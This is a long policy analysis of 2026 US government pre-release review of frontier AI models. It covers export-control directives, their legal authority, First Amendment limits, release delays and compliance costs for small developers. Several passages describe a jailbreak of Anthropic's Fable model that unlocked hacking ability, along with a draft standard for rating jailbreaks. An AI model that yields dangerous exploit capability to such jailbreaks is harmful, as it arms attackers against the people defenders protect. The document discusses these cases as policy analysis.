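The clearest evidence of a threat comes from Kessler's answer to Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, who asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the June order's process, and that the industry now knew this. A senior official thus told Congress that the government might use a compulsory power against companies that stay out of a voluntary program.

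A developer also has other business with the government to protect. OpenAI provides AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, and Anthropic was already fighting the department's decision to label it a "supply chain risk".

However, officials acted in the Fable case over a jailbreak that came to light after launch and what they considered a poor response to it, not over a refusal to be tested. Anthropic had taken part in testing and still lost the model. The case should still worry developers, since joining the review doesn't protect a company if officials change their minds three days after release.

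Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that large developers may welcome the arrangement, so their compliance doesn't prove that they are afraid. They help write the rules, they gain the government's endorsement, and they and their partners get early access that smaller competitors lack. One law firm has urged clients to approach agencies "proactively" to become trusted partners. On this view, the review works more by giving participants privileges than by granting permission to release, and those left out have the most reason to complain.

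OpenAI probably had both motives. A company releasing a covered model against officials' wishes would be a better test of the White House's claim that the companies decide. If the company faced no consequences, the claim would be much easier to believe. No such release is publicly known.

### Whether anyone can know the standard

In late June the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody knew the requirements for getting "licensed". The foundation thought even the administration didn't know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

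That was fair at the time. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, had sent Lutnick twelve questions about the Anthropic letter. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria would restore access (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Lutnick's letter of June 26 referred to "diversion risks" and appropriate safeguards but gave no test that another company could apply to its own model.

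The August framework should have made the program clearer to the companies that have seen it, but everyone else still has to guess at its terms. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms that were not briefed may not opt in because they know too little about the program. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, according to the Daily Signal.

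It is possible to write a standard, though it is harder than it sounds. After the Fable episode Anthropic began drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
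- How easily can someone find it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two questions, because it achieved nothing that weaker models couldn't and worked only for a narrow task. But Anthropic also described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anyone might think of that, so it could score high on the fourth question. The draft doesn't weight the questions, so officials who care most about discoverability could still justify acting where Anthropic would not, though both sides would know what they disagreed about.

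Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS could publish technical thresholds through its existing holding category for items not yet on its regular control list, so that all developers would face the same rule. Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, but he also told the committee he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

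### Whether a developer can appeal

Since the 2026 order creates no enforceable rights, a developer would have to rely on export law, which offers little more protection. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to sue agencies for acting arbitrarily or skipping required steps. An exporter can often ask the head of BIS to reconsider an action, but in this case the head, Kessler, would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss.

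A court can still decide whether officials exceeded the power Congress gave them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). Its central claim was that the directive exceeded the government's powers under export-control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the judge never ruled on the question.

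This could easily happen again. A company that depends on officials' goodwill has a strong reason to negotiate instead of suing, and if the restriction ends within weeks, a court may find nothing left to decide. Judges can make an exception for short-lived government actions that are likely to recur, but only if someone continues the case after the restriction ends.

Informal requests are even harder to challenge. OpenAI received no order that a judge could set aside, so it would have had to show that the request was really a threat. It would then have had to keep working with the officials it had accused.

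The critics have the stronger argument on all three counts for June and early July. Two companies couldn't sell their best models to the public until officials were satisfied. The officials weren't bound by a published standard, and the companies had no effective way to appeal. But this doesn't mean that every later release needed the same consent.

### The security case for acting

Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 is the best argument for the government's position. The company says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same model with safeguards added. Anyone who found a jailbreak that worked broadly would in effect have Mythos, and Anthropic had said in advance that someone would probably find one eventually.

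On June 12 officials couldn't be sure how widely Amazon's technique would work. It can be reasonable to stop access first and investigate afterwards, because a company can restore access to a model in a day but a hospital can't undo a break-in. Conner accepts part of this argument, writing that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. But Conner objects to the secrecy, the lack of limits, and leaving such a power with a president who has a record of going after opponents.

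Stopping the models also harmed security. Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ. During the shutdown, defenders using Mythos 5 to find such issues, including some in allied countries, lost access to it, while attackers could still use every other model on the market. Officials could have reduced the harm by exempting Glasswing partners in the first letter. Two weeks later, they exempted a list of organizations.

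The strongest case is for a short emergency stop while experts check a specific danger. That case weakens each day after the check is done. It also does little to justify approving GPT-5.6's customers one by one, because OpenAI had reported no comparable jailbreak and had rated the model below its own highest danger level.

Anthropic wants government officials to be able to block unsafe models under a law with a fair and transparent process.

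### What export law reaches

BIS controls exports of goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending such an item abroad is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items with their technical specifications. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters named particular customers that might be involved in weapons programs. The Anthropic letter was the first to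 cover every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick relied on two powers, and neither fits the letter well. A BIS regulation allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, a list that includes China and Russia but not Canada or Britain. The Export Control Reform Act has a broader provision for "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. But the four House members pointed out that Congress required an interagency process and public notice under that provision, and asked whether the department had met those requirements.

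Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one. That may be a good answer under the military intelligence regulation, but it is less obviously one under the emerging-technology provision, the only one of the two that could easily justify a worldwide rule.

Mayer Brown found two further problems. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Fable's customers use it that way. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. The bill isn't conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law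 just to remove doubt.

A court would have decided these questions without deferring to the department's reading of the statute, since the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. Judges still defer considerably to officials on the facts of national security, however. Legion had a good argument about the statute's scope but a much weaker one about whether Mythos was dangerous.

Export law also has a practical limit that developers may learn to use. The letter kept Anthropic from serving Americans only because the company couldn't tell which of its customers were American. A developer that had verified its users' status in advance could keep serving Americans after receiving the same letter. Export law is also weaker against weights that anyone can already download, because the regulations generally don't cover published software.

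### Why a general license would probably need Congress

A rule requiring approval before any developer releases a frontier model to Americans would need another source of authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress before they decide questions of great economic and political importance. Whether to require approval for every leading AI model is almost certainly such a question, and no existing law clearly mentions such approval.

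Just Security gives the 2026 order little credit for saying it creates no mandatory license. The president couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute, and courts would have quickly blocked the attempt. The disclaimer still has some value, because a developer can quote it to any official who claims the review is compulsory.

Congress could supply the missing authority, and several bills would give officials a power to halt a model.

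### The First Amendment questions

Even a law passed by Congress would have to respect the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and go to court promptly to defend a ban. A system with a secret threshold and no route to a judge would fail that test, but whether the test applies depends on how much of an AI model counts as speech.

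The First Amendment gives computer code some protection. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and courts too little oversight. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

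Model weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote individually and nobody can read as an argument. The government would say they are closer to a machine part than to a pamphlet. A researcher who publishes weights could reply that other researchers study and build on them, so publication is how the field shares what it has learned. A court might accept both points. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A law aimed only at a model's hacking ability could survive in the same way, provided it didn't restrict much more than necessary.

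Neither Fable nor GPT-5.6 would have tested that question, because their makers sell access and keep the weights. The argument for these models would be about their outputs. A company can argue that training a model to answer in a certain way resembles editing, and its customers can argue that they have a right to receive the answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about its feed as expression, but some justices doubted that the same holds when an AI system makes the choices. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words are speech.

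A working exploit is a poor candidate for protection because the harm comes from running it. But the June 12 letter cut off access to an entire general-purpose model, which people also used for ordinary writing and programming.

A national security rationale would help the government in court. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, even though some 170 million Americans used it. The justices accepted that Congress was worried about foreign access to users' data, not about what people said. A private letter or telephone request would be harder to defend, because Congress passed the TikTok law and a court reviewed it before it took effect.

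The constitutional problem would be much clearer if officials used their influence over a release to change the opinions a model expresses. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress views the government dislikes. Conner fears that the administration could secretly demand such changes as a condition of release, and points to its executive order against "woke AI". Conner gives no example of this happening, and everything known about the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases concerns hacking. But a company that received such a demand privately, with its launch date at stake, might well keep quiet about it.

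## How much pretesting delays releases

Even a review with clear legal authority, published rules and a right of appeal would take time, and weeks matter in the competition between AI companies. How much a review delays a release depends on what else happens during it. A 30-day review can delay a release by 30 days, or not at all if the developer would have spent that month on its own tests.

### Why developers object to waiting

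By the time a frontier model is ready for review, its developer has already paid to train it, and it earns nothing from customers until it goes on sale. Meanwhile, competitors keep improving their models. The Chinese company Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on October 23, 2026, at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The two models performed about equally in Moonshot's own tests, and 12 days after the launch anyone could download Kimi's weights. Customers won't pay double for long unless they get a better model, so an American developer has limited time to earn back what it spent.

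Delays also hurt customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. If a business spends $30,000 a month running such tasks on the older model, and the savings carry over to its work, a 30-day wait for the new model costs it more than $20,000.

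The law firm Skadden told customers to "prepare for possible delays in public availability" under the 2026 order. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* advises companies to specify in their contracts who pays for a delay caused by a review, since neither developer nor customer controls the timing.

The argument about China has had the most political effect. David Sacks used it against the May draft of the order, which proposed a 90-day window when some companies wanted 14 days. Even people who want AI to advance more slowly accept part of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

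OpenAI complained that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from people who protect computer systems. Attackers don't have to wait for a review, because they can already download capable models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates that contained them.

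Together, these points make a serious objection. A review slows only the developers that cooperate, while foreign competitors and criminals carry on as before. The delay therefore harms the companies, customers and defenders that the policy is supposed to protect.

### The record since August 2026

Measuring the delay requires knowing how long a developer spent on its own tests, how long outside testers and officials had the model, and how much these periods overlapped. The table covers major American models released between August and November 2026, with GPT-5.6 for comparison. A dash marks a missing figure and doesn't prove that anyone withheld it.

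| Model | Release | Developer's own tests | Outside testers | Federal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to about 20 companies, July 9 to the public | — | — | 12 days from preview to reported clearance |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About September 1 | — | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 to selected organizations, then more widely | Several weeks of delay, total time missing | UK institute and Apollo Research, time missing | — |
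| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | — | — | — |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | — | — | — |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (update) | October 7 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | — | — | — |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | By October 24 | — | — | — |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26 | — | — | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | — | — | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17 | — | — | — |

Some of the dates are approximate. The September dates for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and the October date for Gemini 4 Argon come from a Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). Muse Wonder was out by late October, when *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) called it new. The dates for the two smaller OpenAI releases that month are those of their safety documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026).

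Astra has the fullest entry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names the British institute and Apollo Research, a private testing organization, as outside evaluators of whether the model behaves as intended. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the day that model launched. The date shows roughly when testing had to end, but not when it began.

The only measured federal delay is the 12 days for GPT-5.6, or 13 counting to the public launch. TechTarget rounds it to "about two weeks". OpenAI was also making changes during that time and might have needed some of those days anyway, so the review may not account for the whole delay. The episode also came before the August framework, so it is weak evidence of how long a review takes under the current rules.

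The gaps between releases are easier to measure. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 about 84 days later and Fable 5.2 about 69 days after that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 followed 75 days after Astra. Anthropic's gap shrank and OpenAI's grew, so these intervals, only two per company, show no sign of a general slowdown since the review began.

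The review may have delayed releases even if they come as often as before, because every release could be late by a similar amount.

### A shift or a slowdown

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days, and each model must then wait 30 days for a review. If the next model is already in training, the developer loses 30 days once. Every release moves back by 30 days, but they are still 60 days apart. If the developer can't start on the next model until the last one is out, the releases are 90 days apart, and the delay grows with each model:

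| | No review | Next model already in training | Next model waits for the last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Second model | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| Third model | Day 120 | Day 150 | Day 210 |
| Fourth model | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 300 |

The fourth model is still only 30 days late in the middle column but 120 days late in the last column, where the developer releases about four models a year instead of six.

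Most real cases probably fall in between. If a fraction *f* of each wait holds up work on the next model, and the wait is *w* days, then the *n*th model is late by:

*w* × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *f*]

If each model waits 30 days for testing and a fifth of that wait carries over to every later model, the fourth model is released 48 days late. Disagreements about delay are therefore mostly about *f*, the share of each wait that carries over.

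*f* is probably small for a wait that applies only to release. Leading developers work on several models at once, as the autumn's releases show, and nothing in the 2026 order stops them from training the next one while they wait. A shift in release dates also costs less revenue than it seems to. If Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 had both come out 30 days later, Fable 5.1 would still have been Anthropic's newest Fable model for 69 days. But Anthropic would have sold the older Fable 5 for an extra month and might have lost some customers to rivals in that time.

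Delaying a release can slow work on later models, because revenue from one model helps pay for the computers that train the next, and developers learn from how customers use a model. The larger risk is that a review also stops a company's own staff from using the model, which would slow work on every later one.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI could take over AI research. They assumed that a developer must wait before using each new frontier model in its research. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the waits add up, but not much longer, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which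 is only slightly worse.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made its own estimates and also found that waits add up, though not at every stage. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both forecasts rest on guesses about a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Still, they show why it matters what a wait blocks. If the August framework's reported limit on employees' access applies to the developer's own staff, the wait would be closer to a slowdown in development than a shift in release dates.

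A shortage of testers could also slow the pace of releases, rather than just shift their dates. American developers made at least ten of the releases in the table within 11 weeks. A team that reviews one model at a time and takes 30 days over each could review only two or three in that period. Many of these models may fall below the NSA's threshold, but if half of them needed a review, the queue would grow every month and each developer would wait longer than the one before.

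### The lead over Chinese models

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap was 93 days.

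The gap widened because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. A lead measured this way grows by a day every day until one does, then drops. It also varies between releases. The Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were 130 and 95 days behind when their weights came out. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026.

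A wait that delayed American releases and left Chinese ones alone would take the following out of the lead, in days:

| Length of wait | Left of 64 (Kimi at release) | Left of 93 (December 3) | Left of about 120 (Epoch AI's average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50 | 79 | 106 |
| 30 days | 34 | 63 | 90 |
| 90 days | None, 26 days behind | 3 | 30 |

Suppose, for example, that Anthropic had Fable 5.1 ready on September 1, and that this date included no review time. With a 14-day wait, the public would have got the model on September 15. With a 30-day wait, it would have come out on October 1, still three weeks before Moonshot started selling Kimi K3.1 Pro. With a 90-day wait, it would have come out on November 30, when customers had already been able to buy a Chinese model at least as good for more than a month.

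So the objection was strong against the 90-day draft. It is weaker but not trivial against the current 30 days, since any company would worry about losing between a quarter and half of its commercial lead. Developers could absorb a 14-day wait fairly easily.

This is only a lead in publicly available models, and it matters more for sales than for national security because officials and the developer have the model throughout the review. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true technical lead could be longer. If the next American model is already in training, delaying a release doesn't make Chinese engineers more capable or American engineers less capable.

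A release wait might even slow Chinese developers. American companies and agencies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. To the extent that this is true, delaying an American release also delays anyone who wants to copy the model, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the wait. Moonshot says its gains with Kimi K3 came from its own design, and 佘 points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. This suggests that the effect is limited but doesn't rule it out.

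The figures in the table are for a one-time shift in the release schedule, such as losing 30 days once. If each wait also delayed the next model, the lost time would add up, and American developers would lose the lead after a few releases, even with a short window.

### Overlapping the tests and setting a deadline

Developers need time to test a finished model whether or not the government is involved. The delay caused by a review is only the extra time beyond that. Suppose the developer's own tests take 20 days after training ends, and officials need 30 days:

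| Arrangement | Release after training ends | Delay caused by the review |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's tests only | 20 days | None |
| Review starts after those tests | 50 days | 30 days |
| Both start when training ends | 30 days | 10 days |
| Review starts 15 days before training ends, plus 5 days to recheck the final version | 20 days | None |

The last arrangement depends on testing checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model that is still in training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how this could work when a company waits before using a model internally. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and tests them while training continues. It also files a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which version the developer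 tested.

The same method would suit a federal review, and it would help CAISI confirm that it had tested the right model. annawang also considered blocking further training during the wait, but decided against it because developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints, and improvements in training methods would build up during the wait and arrive all at once.

Early testing is limited because an early version of a model may lack the final safeguards. Officials could measure hacking ability on that version and test the safeguards in the last few days before release, but they would have to repeat the hacking tests if a late change made the model much more capable.

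A deadline also lets companies plan. A developer that knows a review will take at most 30 days can set a launch date, order computing capacity and warn its customers. For a business with a contract to fulfill, not knowing whether a model will arrive in two weeks or two months can be worse than a definite month's wait. In July 2026 developers had little information to plan with. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described weeks of uncertainty about how the review would work and which models it would cover.

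The deadline in the 2026 order covers officials' early access. As TechTarget notes, the order doesn't specify what happens if officials find a security problem, and fixing one could take longer than finding it.

Short deadlines also make the tests less thorough. annawang expects some problems to take longer to appear as models improve, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together or when a model remembers its earlier work on a long task. The proposal would start with a wait of 10 days and might raise it to 90. A 90-day wait before release would help testers, but on Raschka's figures it would use up nearly all of the public lead. Starting the tests during training is the only way to give testers more time without delaying the release.

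### What defenders gain from early access

Trusted partners can use a model while its general release is delayed. If a browser maker among them uses the model to find a flaw in the first week, fixes it in the second and sends out the update in the third, users are protected before most attackers can try the model. On this view, releasing the model to everyone on the first day would help defenders less than the objection implies, because attackers would get it at the same time.

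The benefit reaches only people whose software a partner fixes. A local utility with an unusual control system may get nothing from a browser update, and it has to wait like other customers for the model that could check its system. Small organizations also tend to install updates late.

Epoch AI's Firefox example also shows that finding more flaws during the review could create more opportunities for attackers, unless partners ship their updates as soon as they publish the fixes. Many software projects publish a fix in their code before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people still running the old version. A freely available model can now do much of that work.

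Early access also doesn't require a federal review, since developers already stage their releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would go to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and to paying users over the following days. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the first group consisted of businesses. A few days is too short for most organizations to find and fix flaws, so a government could help by asking for a longer head start. GPT-6.2, by contrast, reached OpenAI's programming tool, its developer service and ChatGPT Work all at once.

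### Delays that companies choose

Developers sometimes hold models back without being asked. OpenAI held back Astra about a month before its release, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). OpenAI pulled another release over security concerns at the end of September, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected GPT-6.1 to be late. 佘 lists GPT-6.1 Sol among September's releases, so either the delay was very short or it affected a different version.

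Anthropic's most discussed delay was to training. In November 2026 the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the company's model weights and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Customers kept access to all of Anthropic's current models.

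A six-week delay in training may cost a developer less than a 30-day delay in release. A developer that postpones training hasn't yet spent the money for it and can use the time for research that improves the eventual training run, while one that postpones a release has a finished product it can't sell. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

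People disagree about how much the training delay achieves. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

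Both can be right, because Amodei is comparing Anthropic with its competitors, while the AI Futures Project is estimating when anyone will build dangerous AI. Anthropic and everyone else continue their research during the delay. A 30-day wait before release would probably change the date when someone builds dangerous AI even less, since it wouldn't hold up training or research. This weakens the claim that pretesting would make America lose its technical lead and, equally, any hope that a release review would give society much more time to prepare for dangerous AI. The main benefit of such a review has to come from finding and fixing problems.

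Delays that developers chose themselves show that they can survive a wait of several weeks. But a company that sets its own delay can pick a quiet month, keep using the model internally and stop waiting if a rival gets too close. It doesn't have that freedom during a federal review it feels unable to leave.

Competition also limits how long a company will wait by itself. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. A wait that applied to all American developers would ease the pressure among them, because each would know that the others were also waiting. Under a voluntary review, they can't be sure of that. If one developer gives officials 30 days and another skips the review, the second gains a month, which can be half of a developer's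 lead in this market.

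## What pretesting costs smaller and open-weight developers

Every developer loses something from a 30-day wait, but a large company can sell its older models in the meantime, while a small one may have nothing else to sell. Some of the testing also costs about as much for a company with 50 employees as for one with 5,000.

### The argument from fixed costs

A developer going through a serious review needs testers who understand dangerous abilities, secure storage for the unreleased model, outside specialists in subjects such as biological weapons, and lawyers who can deal with several federal agencies. Lawyers need as much time to read the rules for a small developer as for a large one, and secure storage is no cheaper for a model that cost less to train.

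Suppose all this costs $2 million. The figure is invented for illustration, but it is easy to reach. At the $350,000 a year that the Institute for Progress allows for a technical employee, four testers would cost $1.4 million, leaving $600,000 for everything else. The burden depends on what the developer spent on training:

| Cost of the training run | The $2 million bill as a share of it |
|---|---|
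| $5 million | 40% |
| $20 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $300 million | 0.7% |

A developer with $5 million to spend might decide not to train a model at all if it also had to pay for pretesting. The same bill would be a very small part of a $300 million budget, and a developer spending that much could use the same testers and lawyers for its next five models.

The leading companies are close to the bottom row or beyond it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training programs for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Unless testing costs rise as quickly, the largest companies will be able to afford them more easily every year.

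Some testing costs are lower for smaller models. Computing costs depend on how expensive the model is to run, so a small developer with a cheap model would pay much less than a large developer to run the same test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a cost of $46,000 for 242 runs of tests for AI agents, or about $190 a run. The cost per run varied enormously, partly because Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10.

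But a developer that saves money on tests could miss an ability that a better-funded attacker would find. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that models do better the more one spends on running them, and suggests that a thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

The burden also depends on who does the testing. When CAISI tests a model, federal staff do most of the work and the developer mainly supplies access and answers questions. That could remove much, but not all, of the $2 million. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington during the review of GPT-5.6, and a startup with a dozen engineers can't easily spare two of them for two weeks. A company that wanted to run the classified benchmark itself would presumably also need employees with security clearances.

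### How a threshold changes the result

A rule that covers only expensive models limits how heavy the burden can get:

largest possible share = cost of testing ÷ cost of the cheapest model covered

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 order, costs around $100 million. With that threshold, the $2 million bill would be at most about 2% of training costs, and the developer with $5 million to spend would owe nothing. The paper also counted fewer than 10 developers worldwide with models above even the lower level of 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

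This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $20 million and officials did not change the threshold, the testing bill could reach 10% of the cost of a covered model. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers smaller companies over time, while also missing more of the capable models.

A threshold based on ability can cover small developers, because a model that is cheap to build can still be good at hacking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites DeepSeek as a small company that built a hugely influential model, and notes that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by number of employees. Under the 2026 order, a 40-person company whose closed model passed the NSA's threshold would face the same process as Google if it took part.

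Lawmakers can also exempt small companies directly. California and New York treat a frontier developer as "large" if it had at least $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a startup that only builds an app on someone else's model isn't covered. The California report warns that revenue thresholds can miss important developers, since a company can build a dangerous model before it has much revenue.

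Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) nevertheless recommended selecting developers instead of individual models. The group, which wants stronger federal rules, reasoned that a system's abilities now depend on both the model and the software and computing power around it. A short list of developers would spare most small companies, but officials would have to keep adding to it as newcomers caught up.

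A well-designed threshold would be hardest on the companies just above it. A startup that has raised $150 million and spent $100 million of it on one model can't easily find another $2 million for testing, even though that would be only 2% of its training costs.

### What the published estimates measure

None of the published estimates records what a small developer actually paid. They predict the cost of different duties, using methods of very different quality:

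| Estimate | Duty | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 2024 | Quarterly federal reports | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together | Agency judgment, no calculation shown |
| Rinehart | The same | 333 hours a year per company | Commerce's total divided by 15 companies |
| Rinehart | The same, first year | 280 to 1,140 hours per company | Chatbots playing compliance officers |
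| AEI | New York's RAISE Act, first year | 1,070 to 2,810 hours per company | Chatbots asked to read the bill |
| The Future Society | Draft EU rules for general-purpose models | 0.07% to 1.34% of investment | Staffing assumptions, interviews and costs in other industries |
| *Red Teaming AI Policy* | The EU AI Act | Up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs | Figures taken from earlier studies |

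The Commerce Department's estimate covers paperwork but doesn't include testing. In its Federal Register notice, the department certified that the proposed rule would have no significant impact on small businesses, because small companies don't usually have the resources to reach the compute thresholds. The size standard it used limits small businesses to $47 million in revenue and 1,500 employees, so a startup with no revenue and a billion dollars from investors could count as small. At the time, though, the department knew of no small company that would have to report.

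In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025), who works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, divided the 5,000 hours among the 15 companies that the department thought might be covered, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart cites a California study that put lawyers' wages at $100.61 an hour. At that rate, 333 hours would cost about $33,500, a tiny expense for a company that spends $100 million on training.

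Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the department that its figure was much too low. Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, predicted a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. That is at least $1,700 an hour over the department's estimate of 333 hours, so Wan must have expected far more work than the department did. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

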